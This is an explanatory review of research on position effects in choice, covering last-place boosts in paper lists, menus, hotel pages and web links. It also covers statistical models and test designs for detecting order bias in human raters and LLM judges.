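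These lists also allow a check on the NBER calculation. In the shuffled lists, the last paper's lead over papers in the middle shrank by 2.7 percentage points for every ten papers added, and the coefficients imply that it would disappear at about 26 papers. The lead over the second-from-last paper did not shrink. This fits a boost that persists while the U shape fades. The break-even length is close to the NBER's 27 for hits, though that may be partly a coincidence. When Harris and colleagues analysed total downloads instead of individual readers' decisions, they found no significant change in the last-place effect with list length.

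Shuffling is especially useful for links on a website, because the last link is often a different kind of link from the others. *Examining the Order Effect of Website Navigation Menus With Eye Tracking* notes that people expect "Home" at one end of a menu and help or account pages at the other. A help page in last place may get many clicks because many visitors need help.

*Primacy and recency effects on clicking behavior* (Murphy, Hofacker and Mizerski, 2006) reports two field experiments. Two earlier papers had reported that the chance of a click fell steadily down a list of links. Murphy and colleagues confirmed the advantage of the first link but found that visitors to a website also clicked more on links at the end. According to Harris and colleagues, this work randomized the order of links on restaurant websites, which would rule out the simplest explanation, that the last links were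 more useful.

Hofacker and Murphy (2009), in *Consumer web page search, clicking behavior and reaction time*, followed this up with the server logs of one restaurant's website. More than 40,000 visitors clicked the last several links at a higher rate than those in the middle, so the boost seems to have covered more than the final item. But in the shuffled lists of economics papers, the second-from-last paper had no advantage. One restaurant's links are a narrow basis for generalising, even with this many visitors.

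The eye-tracking data, from 147 people and 15 website menus of six to ten links, show no sign that people look at the ends first. A link's distance from the middle of the menu was not significantly related to how soon people first looked at it, and people took 8 seconds longer on average to find links in the second half. This does not contradict the restaurant results, because visitors may reach the last link late and still click on it. Also, nobody reordered the menus, so differences between the links may have hidden a small effect of position.

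Printed menus also show people all the options at once. In *Nudge to nobesity II*, Dayan (2011) gave 240 students one of four versions of a pizzeria menu and asked them to choose one item from each category. Each category had four to ten items, and the versions moved items between the ends and the middle. Of the choices that could be compared, 56 per cent were made when the item was at an end of its category and 44 per cent when it was nearer the middle. Items did almost exactly as well in last place as in first.

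A café in Tel Aviv then alternated two versions of its real menu over 30 days, and the split was 55 to 45. The waiters who recorded the orders knew the menu was changing, but not what the researchers were looking for. The café test did not compare first place with last, so the evidence that the two are nearly equal comes from the students' choices.

### Hotels on a booking page

An experiment in Israel tested whether position matters when people choose a hotel, which costs more than a coffee and which they might compare more carefully. In the experiment, 858 adults from an online panel each chose a hotel for a weekend in Tel Aviv from a page that imitated a booking site. The page listed ten real four-star hotels with similar prices ($144 to $184 a night) and guest ratings (7.0 to 7.8 out of 10). Each participant saw one of ten versions of the page, assigned at random. Across the ten versions,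 each hotel appeared once in every position.

If position made no difference, each place would get about 10 per cent of the choices. The first three places got 12.8, 13.1 and 12.7 per cent, while the fifth and sixth got only 6 and 6.6 per cent. The remaining five averaged just under 10 per cent, and among these the places at the bottom of the page got the most. Hotels at the bottom were chosen more often than those in the middle but less often than those at the top. A departure this large from equal shares would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments.

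The researchers also fitted a curve to the choices, adjusting for price and guest rating. Its lowest point falls between the sixth and seventh places. The odds of choosing the last hotel are about a third higher than at that point, and the odds of choosing the first are nearly twice as high. The curve is good evidence for a U shape, but because the method always produces a smooth curve, it can't show whether the last hotel had an advantage that the eighth and ninth did not.

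Participants could open a page with more photos and details for each hotel, and the pages they opened give some indication of where they looked more closely. They opened between three and four on average, and more often for hotels near the top and bottom of the list than for those in the middle. When the researchers grouped participants by how many pages they had opened, this pattern was not statistically clear in every group. A hotel had a 21 per cent chance of being the final choice if the participant had opened its page and a 3.5 per cent chance otherwise.

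This suggests that some of the advantage arises before the final choice, when people decide which hotels to look at more closely. But participants had already seen each hotel's name, photo, price and rating on the main page, so they may have opened the pages of hotels they already favoured. Clicks therefore separate extra attention from a preference for the position less cleanly than eye-tracking could.

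When asked what had influenced them, participants mentioned photos, prices and reviews, but nobody mentioned position. However, nobody had to pay for or stay in the hotel. The ten hotels also had similar prices and ratings, so position could affect the choice more than it would in a list with one obvious bargain.

### How well the designs separate position from quality

Of the five main sets of evidence, the hotel experiment best separates position from quality. Every hotel appeared in every position, and people were randomly assigned a version of the list, so a hotel's popularity could not favour one end. The shuffled economics lists separate the two almost as well, and have the advantage of recording the behaviour of people who did not know they were in an experiment.

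The restaurant links come third because, according to Harris and colleagues, Murphy and colleagues randomised their order. The NBER email is fourth. Nobody deliberately randomised its order, and delays and submission days affected it, but authors had little opportunity to influence their place, and the known signs of quality were spread fairly evenly through the list. The NBER email also provides the most useful estimates of the last-place boost's size, because they separate the boost from the trend across the list.

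Authors could choose where their papers appeared in arXiv announcements by timing their submissions. In hep-th, papers submitted at the last minute attracted more citations even than other papers in last place. Excluding the last-minute papers removes the most obvious self-selection, but it does not make the rest a random sample.

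## Why would the last item recover, and when does the middle win instead?

The hotel page and the shuffled economics lists show that last place can attract choices whichever item is there. Researchers have suggested at least five explanations, which lead to different predictions about who favours the last item and what would weaken the effect.

| Possible reason | What should follow if it is right |
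|---|---|
| Some readers start at the bottom | Each reader favours one end, and some people choose from the bottom up |
| Attention lapses and returns when the end is in sight | The same reader favours both ends while working down the list, and the last few items gain, not just the final one |
| People remember both ends better | The boost is largest when people choose from memory, and shrinks if something distracts them before they choose |
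| Hurried readers skim the prominent places | Only the most conspicuous places gain, and the boost shrinks when readers have time |
| Readers expect quality at the ends | The boost appears only where readers have some ground for that belief |

Several of these could apply to the same list. As Feenberg and colleagues point out, readers may go through it in different ways.

### Readers who start at the bottom

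Suppose a share r of readers start at the bottom of a list and work up, while the rest start at the top and work down. After each item, every reader has the same chance, c, of going on to the next. Let m be the share of readers who reach the middle item. In a list of 11, the middle item is five steps from either end, so m = c⁵. The far end is five steps further, so a share m² of readers complete the list.

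The middle item is equally far from both starting points, so a share m of all readers examine it. All the readers who start at the bottom examine the last item, and so do the few from the top who get that far:

share who examine the last item = r + (1 − r) × m².

The last item's lead over the middle one is therefore

r + (1 − r) × m² − m = (1 − m) × [r − (1 − r) × m].

Some readers give up before the middle, so 1 − m is positive. The lead is positive exactly when r is greater than (1 − r) × m, which means

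m < r / (1 − r).

If a fifth of readers start at the bottom, the last item gets more attention than the middle when less than a quarter of readers (0.2/0.8) reach the middle. That share is 16.8 per cent with c = 0.7, so the last item gets more attention, and 32.8 per cent with c = 0.8, so the middle does.

| Chance of going on after each item | Examine the first item | Examine the sixth (middle) | Examine the tenth | Examine the eleventh (last) |
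|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80.6% | 16.8% | 17.2% | 22.3% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 32.8% | 26.7% | 28.6% |

Each reader's attention declines steadily from where they started. The U shape in the first row comes from adding two declining curves that run in opposite directions. The second row has no U shape, but its last item still has more readers than the one above it. The cascade model rules out even this smaller rise.

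On arXiv, some readers did use a reversed list, but too few to explain the whole boost. In the model, even if 20% of readers use the reversed list (r = 0.2), the first paper gets about four times as many readers as the last. The true share was lower, because roughly 1,500 people in each of the two particle physics fields got the list by email in the usual order, according to Haque and Ginsparg.

Other fields would provide a better test than particle physics and astrophysics, the only two that Haque and Ginsparg's comparison covers. About 75 per cent of web readers in mathematics and 85 per cent in computer science used the reversed lists. The model predicts that the last item will beat the first whenever r is above one half, so in those fields the bottom of the official list should be the best position.

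Under the model, a longer list should also increase the last item's lead over the middle one once fewer than half of readers reach the middle. Bottom-up readers still begin at the last item, while fewer readers from either end reach the middle. In the NBER emails and the shuffled economics lists, the lead seemed to shrink instead.

That evidence is unsettled, because two analyses of the shuffled lists disagree about how list length affects the boost for last place. Novarese and Wilson's 2013 version of the study by Harris and colleagues counted total downloads and split the lists at the median length of 11 papers. Shuffled lists of 4 to 11 papers showed almost no position effects, while longer ones showed a boost at both ends. The 2018 version, which analysed individual readers' decisions, found that the boost for last place shrank as lists got longer. List length was not randomized, so longer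 lists may have contained different kinds of papers.

### What the order of downloads shows

The same experiment gives more direct evidence about where people start. Harris and colleagues first rejected three simpler explanations as full accounts of the advantage of first place. Most of the advantage remained after the papers were shuffled, so it didn't exist only because editors put good papers first. Downloads also rose at the last paper, whereas they should have fallen all the way to the bottom if readers took a high place as a sign of quality or tired as they went down the list.

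The rise also appeared in the unshuffled lists, where the last paper got 9 per cent more downloads than the average one. The most promising papers were usually near the top of these lists, so subscribers had no obvious reason to expect anything good at the bottom.

Harris and colleagues then studied individual users, whom they identified by computer address. The service records each download to the second, so they could reconstruct the order in which someone downloaded several papers from one list.

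| Papers the user took from the list | Occasions | From the top down | From the bottom up | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 3,494 | 76% | 24% | not possible |
| Three or more | 2,876 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| Four or more | 1,562 | 67% | 3% | 30% |

Few people work up the list, and some who seem to may do so by chance. The table implies that users who took exactly three papers went from the bottom up about 10 per cent of the time, but random ordering would produce that sequence 17 per cent of the time. Of 441 users who took three or more papers on several occasions, only 2 per cent always went up the list, while 43 per cent always went down.

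If the 67 and 6 per cent represent the two kinds of reader, r in the two-direction model is about 0.08 and the threshold is about 9 per cent. The last paper would then beat the middle one only if fewer than one reader in eleven got as far as the middle. In that case, a middle paper would attract only about a tenth as many readers as the first. But in the shuffled lists, the average paper got 70 per cent as many downloads as the first. People who take three papers from one list may not be typical, but bottom-up readers would have to be far more common among the rest to explain the boost.

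In a second analysis, Harris and colleagues tested whether the same people favour both ends by estimating a separate set of position effects for each user. For 72 per cent of users in the shuffled lists, the effects fell from first place to second from last, then rose at the last. Only 1 per cent had effects that fell all the way. This is weaker evidence against two separate groups than it looks, because these users made only about three downloads each. With so little data, the method pulls each person's estimates towards the average pattern, so it would tend to find that most people resemble the average.

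The timings are more informative, and the mixed orders suggest that some readers go down the list and then come back up. Harris and colleagues describe how this could favour the last item. A reader takes only what looks excellent on the way down, then works up from the bottom with a lower standard until they have enough.

Suppose a reader wants two papers from a list of five, which they would score 6, 9, 6, 4 and 6 out of 10. On the way down the list, they take any paper that scores at least 8, so they take the second. They then go back up, this time accepting any paper that scores at least 5, and take the fifth. The first and third papers score the same as the fifth, but the reader now has two papers and stops before reaching them again.

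These two downloads run from the top down, so the timings would not distinguish this reader from someone who went through the list once. If the reader had wanted three papers, they would have downloaded the one listed third next, and the order (second, fifth, third) would have counted as mixed. The 27 per cent may therefore understate how many people turn back.

The layout of the emails makes it easy to turn back up the list. Each email gives the list twice, first as titles and authors and then with abstracts and download links, so a reader can look through every title before choosing. In the final version of the study, from 2022, Harris and colleagues concluded that the findings best fit people who consider the items from top to bottom and then back up, tiring as they go.

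Readers whose attention drifts in the middle of the list and sharpens near the end would also download mostly from the top down, so the timings can't rule this out. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that physicists may find the daily list a chore, hurry through the middle and concentrate again at the end "for some sense of closure". But if seeing the end approach brings attention back, the second-from-last paper should gain too, and it didn't in the shuffled economics lists.

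### Memory, haste and expectation

People recall the two ends of a list better than the middle, which memory researchers call the serial position effect. A common explanation is that people have more time to rehearse the early items, while the late ones are still fresh when the test begins. Haque and Ginsparg mention another explanation, that items in the middle suffer interference from both sides while those at the ends suffer it from only one.

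Bhui (2022), in *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, tested whether disrupting memory also changes choices. Participants saw five abstract digital images, one at a time for five seconds each, and then named their favourite with no images in view. In the first experiment, with 67 students, some trials had a small letter puzzle between images, which made rehearsal harder. In the first half of the session, the share who chose the first image fell from 25 to 21 per cent. In the second experiment, with 112 people, some trials had about ten seconds of puzzles after the last image, and the share who chose that image also fell from 25 to 21 per cent.

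Each disruption weakened the preference for the image, first or last, that it should affect according to memory research, but recognition didn't follow the same pattern. Puzzles between images made people worse at recognising all the images, not the first in particular, and puzzles at the end had almost no effect on recognition. People remembered their favourites better, but liking those images may have been what made them memorable. The experiments support a link between memory and choice, but they don't show that people choose the last item because they remember it best.

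A list that stays on the page also differs greatly from images that have disappeared. Dayan doubts that diners need to rely much on memory when they have the menu in front of them. Memory could matter more if someone reads an email, gets interrupted and later returns to the items they remember. Feenberg and colleagues list this as a possible explanation, but they favor skimming, in which readers short of time look mainly at a few prominent places.

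Feenberg and colleagues have only weak evidence that skimming explains the last item's advantage. In July and August, when academics may be less busy, last place raised the logarithm of hits by 0.033, compared with 0.182 in the rest of the year. The smaller summer effect on hits fits the skimming explanation, but the boost to downloads was larger in summer, at 0.391 against 0.183. The summer emails contained only 349 papers, and neither summer estimate differs significantly from zero. Feenberg and colleagues accept that research on choice from lists, including their own, lacks tests that clearly separate the explanations.

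Dayan's student experiment doesn't fit the skimming explanation well, because dishes near the ends of the list gained as well as those at the ends. Dishes got 55 per cent of their orders when they were first or last and 45 per cent when they were in the exact middle. Those that moved between second or second-from-last place and a place near the middle gained about as much, with a split of 57 to 43. In the real café, the gain for places near the ends was smaller, 51 to 49, so the pattern may not be stable.

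Readers' expectations of quality might add to the last-place boost in hep-th, where regular readers may have noticed, consciously or not, that strong last-minute papers tended to land at the end of the list. In hep-ph, last-minute papers had no such edge, yet papers in last place still did well, so expectations are a poor explanation there.

### When the middle wins

The best position depends on the setting, according to *Position Effects in Choice from Simultaneous Displays* (Bar-Hillel, 2015), a review of choices in which people see all the options at once. Dishes do better at the beginning or end of a menu, but bottles do better in the middle of a supermarket shelf, and answers do better in the middle of a multiple-choice question. On ballots, the first position is best.

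In *Guess Where*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) found that people who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question tend to guess one in the middle, and that people who write such questions tend to put the right answer there. In single questions, both groups preferred middle places to the ends by as much as 3 or 4 to 1. If questions have four options and their writers favour the middle two by 3 to 1, someone who always guesses B will be right 37.5 per cent of the time instead of 25. Professional test makers balance their answer keys, which removes nearly all of this advantage.

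Other studies had found that people choosing among identical things, such as cans of soup or toilet stalls, also preferred the middle. Bar-Hillel expected the same result when Dayan, another of her students, studied menus, but people favored items at the ends. In *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, Bar-Hillel (2019) recalls treating menus as the exception for years. She eventually decided that although people see a whole menu at once, they read it one item at a time, so position should affect their choices as it does in a sequence.

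In her account, the favoured position depends partly on whether people must go through the options one by one. If they must, as with a menu, the serial position effect favours both ends. If they don't have to, as with identical cans, the middle wins because it gets more visual attention and is easier to reach. When the choice is mental, such as picking a lottery number, the middle may also seem more typical of the whole set, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*.

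The choice also depends on whether the chooser is trying to outguess someone or coordinate with them. A test taker reads the answers in order, which should favour the ends, but tends to guess the middle because the first and last places seem too obvious for hiding the right answer. Obviousness helps when two people want to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked Yale students where and when they would meet someone in Manhattan if they hadn't arranged a time or place. Almost all chose noon, and most of them chose the information booth in Grand Central Station.

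On this account, an end-of-list boost belongs to options that people have to read and can choose simply because they like them, such as research papers, hotels and restaurant links. Ballots fit less well, because voters also read a list of names but the main advantage goes only to the first. Voters may stop at the first acceptable name, though Harris and colleagues cite a study of elections with several winners that rejected this explanation. The account also only partly fits an experiment that Dayan describes. People compared four pairs of stockings without knowing that they were identical, and heavily favoured the pair on the right, which they had examined last. Examining the pairs in order would explain the success of the last pair, but it should have helped the first as well.

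Researchers disagree about whether people prefer the middle item because it is easier to reach. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016), in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, argue that ease of reach should matter just as much when people dislike all the options. They reanalysed an experiment by Li and Epley in which people chose one of three faces or paintings displayed side by side. When the items were attractive, people chose the left one 26 times, the middle one 44 times and the right one 27 times. When the items were unattractive, the counts were 23, 28 and 45.

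The middle item's share fell from 45 to 29 per cent, although the distance to the middle had not changed. Chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 50 such comparisons. In another experiment, people favoured the middle picture when asked which they preferred, but not when asked which they preferred least. Rodway and colleagues also cite displays that researchers had moved to one side of the viewer, where the middle item still won although it was no longer the easiest to reach.

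They think people follow a rule of thumb that the best things are in the middle, which doesn't apply when all the options are bad. This explains the results with disliked items better than ease of reach does. It doesn't explain the results with menus, where the same belief should lead diners to choose items from the middle of the list. Bar-Hillel accepts that people use this rule but thinks ease of reach is a simpler explanation and makes clearer predictions. For example, it predicts that people who say their choice aloud, instead of reaching or pointing, will favour the ends. Nobody had run that experiment when Rodway and colleagues replied to her.

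## Can a comparison of two items reveal a boost at both ends?

A comparison of two items can't reveal a boost at both ends, because a pair has no middle. Any vote the first position gains comes from the last, so the comparison can show which end does better, but not whether both would beat a position in between.

### One number for two places

The usual way to allow for position in the Bradley-Terry model is to include an order term, which Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. Sports statisticians use the same device for home advantage. If a and b are the quality scores and k is the order term, the log-odds that A beats B are

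a − b + k when A comes first, and a − b − k when A comes second.

A positive k favours the first response, and a negative k favours the second. If the scores are equal and k is 0.4, the first response wins 60 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that each place in a display adds its own bonus to the score of whatever stands there, and that an item's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^(score + bonus). With A first and B last, the log-odds that A wins are

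(a + first-place bonus) − (b + last-place bonus) = a − b + (first-place bonus − last-place bonus).

The order term is therefore the difference between two bonuses, and the formula does not include the bonus for a middle place. The table uses invented bonuses and items of equal quality.

| Bonuses for first, middle and last place | Pairs: first / last | Triples: first / middle / last |
|---|---|---|
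| 0.4, 0.2, 0 (declining) | 60% / 40% | 40% / 33% / 27% |
| 0.4, −0.4, 0 (U-shaped) | 60% / 40% | 47% / 21% / 32% |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 (middle favoured) | 60% / 40% | 35% / 42% / 23% |
| 0.7, 0, 0.7 (U-shaped, equal ends) | 50% / 50% | 40% / 20% / 40% |

The top three curves fit the pairs equally well, and a million more votes would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise. In the last row, both ends have a large advantage over the middle, but the pairs show no position bias.

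With three places, there are two independent differences, first minus middle and last minus middle, and a U shape requires both to be positive. In general, m places have m − 1 independent differences, because adding the same amount to every place's bonus doesn't change the predicted choices. For the same reason, the model in *Auditory Sketches*, a study in which listeners sorted sounds into four categories, has a bias for three of the answers and sets the fourth to zero.

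An end-of-list boost too small to produce a U shape is harder to establish with three places, because the trend has to be estimated from a single step, from first place to second. A curve that levels off after first place would look the same as a boost, so the list should be longer.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked language models which colour was best for a child's room, offering two or three colours in every possible order. When offered two, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the first 89 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3 8B, given a different set of colours, did so 86 per cent of the time. With a third colour added, GPT-4o-mini chose the first, second and third colours 55, 31 and 14 per cent of the time, while Llama's choices formed a U shape (40, 10 and 49 per cent). Because the colours differed, this is a poor comparison of the two models, but it shows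 that nearly identical results from pairs can accompany quite different patterns across three items.

Llama's choices also cast doubt on the assumption that a place keeps its bonus when the list grows. First place beat last easily in pairs but lost to it narrowly in triples. The second item in a pair is both the one after the first and the last in the list. With Llama, it did much like the middle colour of three, which lost to first place by 4 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini, it did more like the last colour of three, which lost to first place by about 4 to 1.

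### What a swap test counts

In a swap test, a judge compares the same pair of responses in both orders. Zheng and colleagues report three figures from such a test: consistency, which is the share of pairs in which the same response wins both times, the share in which the judge favours the first position, and the share in which it favours the second. Here is how ten pairs might turn out.

| Winner when A is first | Winner when B is first | Number of pairs | Counts as |
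|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4 | Consistent |
| B | B | 2 | Consistent |
| A | B | 3 | Favours first |
| B | A | 1 | Favours second |

The verdicts were consistent for 60 per cent of pairs, favoured the first position for 30 per cent and favoured the second for 10 per cent. The response shown first won 12 of the 20 verdicts.

Low consistency alone isn't evidence of position bias. The next table gives the expected results for judges whose two verdicts on a pair are independent.

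| Judge and pair | Consistent | Favours first | Favours second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect, equal responses | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Order term of 0.4, equal responses | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Order term of 0.4, one response much better (88% to win without an order effect) | 78% | 15% | 7% |

The unbiased judge in the top row is inconsistent half the time because the responses are equally good. In the other rows the order term is the same, but consistency is much higher when one response is clearly better. The ratio of pairs where the judge favours the first position to pairs where it favours the second is e^(2k), or about 2.2, whatever the gap in quality. Zheng and colleagues built their test pairs by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. They point out that such similar answers make the test hard, so the resulting consistency would be a poor guide to ordinary pairs.

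Researchers can also estimate an order term without swapping any pair. Suppose A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. The log-odds for the three first-placed responses add up to

(a − b + k) + (b − c + k) + (c − a + k) = 3k.

Cai and colleagues prove that a loop of comparisons is enough as long as the order effects around it don't cancel. This works only if each response has a single score that holds against every opponent, which a direct swap doesn't require.

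Position is easier to isolate than some other influences because an answer can be moved without changing its content. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate a judge's taste for elaborate answers from the quality of those answers, because an answer is just as elaborate in every comparison.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a judge sees the same pair in both orders and picks the same position each time. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that language models do this to express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging the results from the two orders, which turns "always the first" into a 50–50 split, helped the paper's preference models predict new choices better.

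Yin and colleagues show how the same behaviour can hide a real preference. Suppose option a is worth 5, option b is worth 5.1, and first place adds 0.2. Each option then wins whenever it comes first, so repeating the comparison doesn't reveal which is better. If random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction affects the first option's value, a wins 62.5 per cent of the time when it is first and b wins 87.5 per cent when it is first, so repeating the comparison in both orders shows that b is better.

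The researchers tried this on twelve pairs of colours by raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, and asking about each pair 600 times. Eight pairs showed a significant preference, but five of those preferences were no stronger than 56 to 44, so "nearly indifferent" describes many of these cases fairly well. The better predictions in *Utility Engineering* don't settle the matter, because averaging would also improve predictions if the hidden preferences were weak.

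### Why an unread response can win

Unlike a searcher, a rater can choose something they haven't looked at. Suppose a rater reads only the first response, picks it if it is better than they expect a typical response to be, and otherwise picks the second. If half of all responses beat that expectation, each position wins half the time, even though the second response gets no attention.

A swap test couldn't distinguish this rater from one who tosses a coin for every verdict. In a quarter of randomly matched pairs, both responses beat expectation, and the rater picks whichever comes first in either order. In another quarter, both fall short, and the rater picks whichever comes second. In the remaining half, one beats expectation and the other doesn't, and the rater picks the better response both times. The rater therefore chooses the same response in both orders for 50 per cent of pairs and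 favours each position in 25 per cent, as coin tosses would on average. But this rater picks the better response 75 per cent of the time, which a researcher could discover only by knowing which response was better.

*Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes* (Cavanagh, Malalasekera and colleagues, 2019) considered much the same rule for two macaques choosing between pictures that stood for different rewards. When a monkey looked directly at only one picture, it was more likely to choose that picture than the rewards alone would predict. The value of the other picture still influenced the choice, though less strongly, so the monkeys weren't just comparing the picture they looked at with an average. They had apparently judged the other picture using peripheral vision. A rater can't read a long answer that way, but can see its length and layout at a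 glance.

The monkeys also looked first at new pictures much more often than at familiar ones, but they didn't choose the new ones more often.

### Attention as a weight, favour as a constant

Psychologists have long studied a similar problem, in which people compare two tones or time intervals and misjudge one because of the order. The sensation-weighting model, described by Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, gives each position its own weight. Adapted to two responses of quality q₁ and q₂, it becomes

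log-odds that the first response wins = w₁ × (q₁ − r) − w₂ × (q₂ − r) + k.

The weights w₁ and w₂ represent how much the content in each position counts. The reference level, r, is what the rater assumes about content they haven't taken in, and k is a constant advantage for the first position. If both weights are 1, the model is the Bradley-Terry model with an order term. If w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and k = 0, it describes a rater who judges only the first response.

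The table gives the first response's chance of winning when both responses are equally good.

| Rater | Both 1 point above r | Both at r | Both 1 point below r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours first place (w₁ = w₂ = 1, k = 0.4) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reads the first more closely (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5, k = 0) | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| Does both (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5, k = 0.4) | 71% | 60% | 48% |

Unequal weights make the order effect depend on quality and can reverse it. Yin and colleagues found such a reversal in AI judges, which tended to favour the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. They believe nobody had documented this shift in human decisions, but Hellström and colleagues describe earlier human experiments, including one on loudness, in which order effects varied with the level of the stimulus. The resemblance doesn't prove that the AI judges gave less weight to the second option,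 because the constant itself could vary with quality.

To estimate the weights, researchers need to vary the quality of one response while keeping the other fixed, then repeat this with the order reversed. A position has more weight if the win rate changes faster with the quality of the response there, which makes the curve of win rate against quality steeper. Schumacher and Voss (2023), in *Duration discrimination*, separate this difference in steepness, which psychologists call a Type B effect, from a sideways shift of the curve, called a Type A effect. In one experiment they discuss, people were better at telling a constant interval from a varying one when the varying interval came second. In the weighting model, this means the second position had more weight.

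A constant preference shifts the curves sideways. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, for example, a lopsided rule for uncertain cases moves the curves for the two orders in opposite directions. But unequal weights can also shift the curves, because the formula's fixed part is k − (w₁ − w₂) × r. A rater who favours first place may therefore produce the same shift as one who reads the first response more closely and expects little of the second.

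Separating them requires conditions in which the weights differ. Hellström's loudness experiment used 16 combinations of tone length and the gap between tones, and he could estimate the reference levels from how the fixed part changed with the weights. They were about 67 and 68 decibels, while the tones averaged nearly 70, so r isn't necessarily the average. With raters, researchers could change the weights by limiting the reading time for one response.

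Vision researchers make a similar distinction. *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* separately models how well people detect a change at each location and how much evidence they need before reporting one there.

### Whether gaze drives choice

Experiments on snacks test more directly whether looking at something makes people choose it. Participants rate snacks, then choose between two while a camera follows their eyes. In the attentional drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a limit for one snack or the other. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, give its average movement at each moment as proportional to

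left value − θ × right value, while the person looks left, and
θ × left value − right value, while the person looks right.

In the original fit θ was 0.3, so a snack counted for 30 per cent of its value while the person looked at the other. Someone who looks left 70 per cent of the time gives the left snack an average weight of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79 and the right one 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Because attention acts as a weight on value, more of it should count against an unattractive item. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* summarises earlier findings that agree with this. The longer people look at an item, the more often they choose it, unless it is aversive, in which case they choose it less often. A rival version of the model adds a fixed amount for whichever snack is in view, which works more like k.

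*A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison* explains that if gaze multiplies value, it should affect choices more when both options are attractive. Zylberberg and colleagues tested this prediction in four datasets. The link between the last look and the choice did not strengthen as the snacks became more attractive, and in some of the data it weakened. The version of the model in which gaze adds a fixed bonus to an option's value also failed to reproduce the gaze patterns.

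They conclude that part of the link between looking and choosing arises because people make up their minds and then look at their choice before pressing the key. This would explain why, in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, people asked to pick the snack they liked less looked more at that one. It doesn't explain the whole link, since a long first look predicted the choice even on some trials with several looks.

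Experiments that steer people's attention typically shift choices by only about 2 to 4 per cent from an even split. If raters looked longer at the last response and also chose it more often, eye-tracking alone couldn't show that the looking caused the choice. To test that, researchers would have to control how long raters saw each response.

### The smallest test that could show a U shape

The minimum design has three candidates, balanced orders and some known differences in quality. If judges see each set in all six possible orders, every candidate appears twice in each place, so a good candidate can't raise the results for one place more than another. Rotating the list would need only three orders, but each candidate would mostly keep the same neighbours. Four candidates have 24 orders and five have 120, so for longer lists researchers may prefer to draw orders at random.

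The analysis should compare first place with the middle and last place with the middle. A general test for unequal shares isn't enough, because it doesn't distinguish a decline from a U shape. When Yin and colleagues used one, the effect size was 0.36 for GPT-4o-mini's declining pattern and 0.35 for Llama's U shape. If the true shares were 36 per cent for first place, 28 for the middle and 36 for last, the analysis would need nearly 800 independent judgments for an 80 per cent chance of detecting either gap. Those judgments should cover many sets of candidates, because repeating one set only shows how judges treat that set.

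Researchers can use answers of known quality to tell whether judges weigh content differently in each position or simply favour some positions. Xu and colleagues made such answers by combining true and false statements about a question. Researchers could place one of these answers alongside two others, replace one of its true statements with a false one, and test both versions in all three positions. If the error lowers the answer's log-odds of winning less in the middle than at the ends, judges give less weight to content in the middle. If it lowers them equally in every position but answers at the ends still win more often, judges favour the ends.

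The test should include both strong and weak sets of candidates, analysed separately, because opposite order effects could cancel out in the total. Names should also vary independently of position. If the first response is always called "Assistant A", a preference for that name looks like a preference for the first position. Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants and found that one judge had a name preference.

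The InstructGPT labellers' existing rankings might also be used to test for a U shape. They are long enough, but the developers would need to have randomised the display order and recorded it.

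## Do human raters favour the response they see first or second?

The evidence is mixed. In one large set of paid comparisons, the second response won slightly more often than the first, though position may not be the cause. Programmers choosing between two pieces of suggested code took the first about six times as often as the second, but many of them may never have read the second.

### A small lead for the second response

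*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of comparisons that Nvidia released for training reward models. Three to five annotators rated two responses to each prompt for helpfulness and other qualities on five-point scales, then judged one response slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both as invalid but couldn't call a tie. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result. Disagreement left 22 per cent of pairs without a winner.

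| Share of pairs | Response 1 | Response 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% | 3.7 points |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% | 1.4 points |
| All preferences | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 points |
| Higher helpfulness rating | 33.9% | 39.3% | 5.4 points |

Response 2 won 53 per cent of the pairs that had a winner, and nearly three-quarters of its lead came from slight preferences.

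Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or the response annotators read last may have made a stronger impression (a recency effect). The data can't distinguish between these explanations because each pair appeared in only one order. Suppose position has no effect and the stronger of two models wins 60 per cent of the time. If the stronger model wrote the second response in two-thirds of pairs, the second response would win 2/3 × 60 + 1/3 × 40, or about 53 per cent of the time. The result would be the same if the responses in both positions were equally good and annotators slightly favoured the second.

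The same annotators who chose between the responses had just rated each one separately for helpfulness, with both in front of them. If reading a response last made it seem better, its rating would rise too, so the ratings are not independent support for the first explanation.

The second response's lead is concentrated in slight preferences, which fits recency fairly well, because people who can't call a tie may settle a close call in favour of what they have just read. However, the second response also led on helpfulness ratings, where annotators could give both responses the same score, so tie-breaking is unlikely to explain the whole lead. The lead could also be mostly slight if the second response came more often from a slightly stronger model. A list of which model wrote each response would test that explanation, and annotators could test recency by labelling a sample of pairs in reverse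 order.

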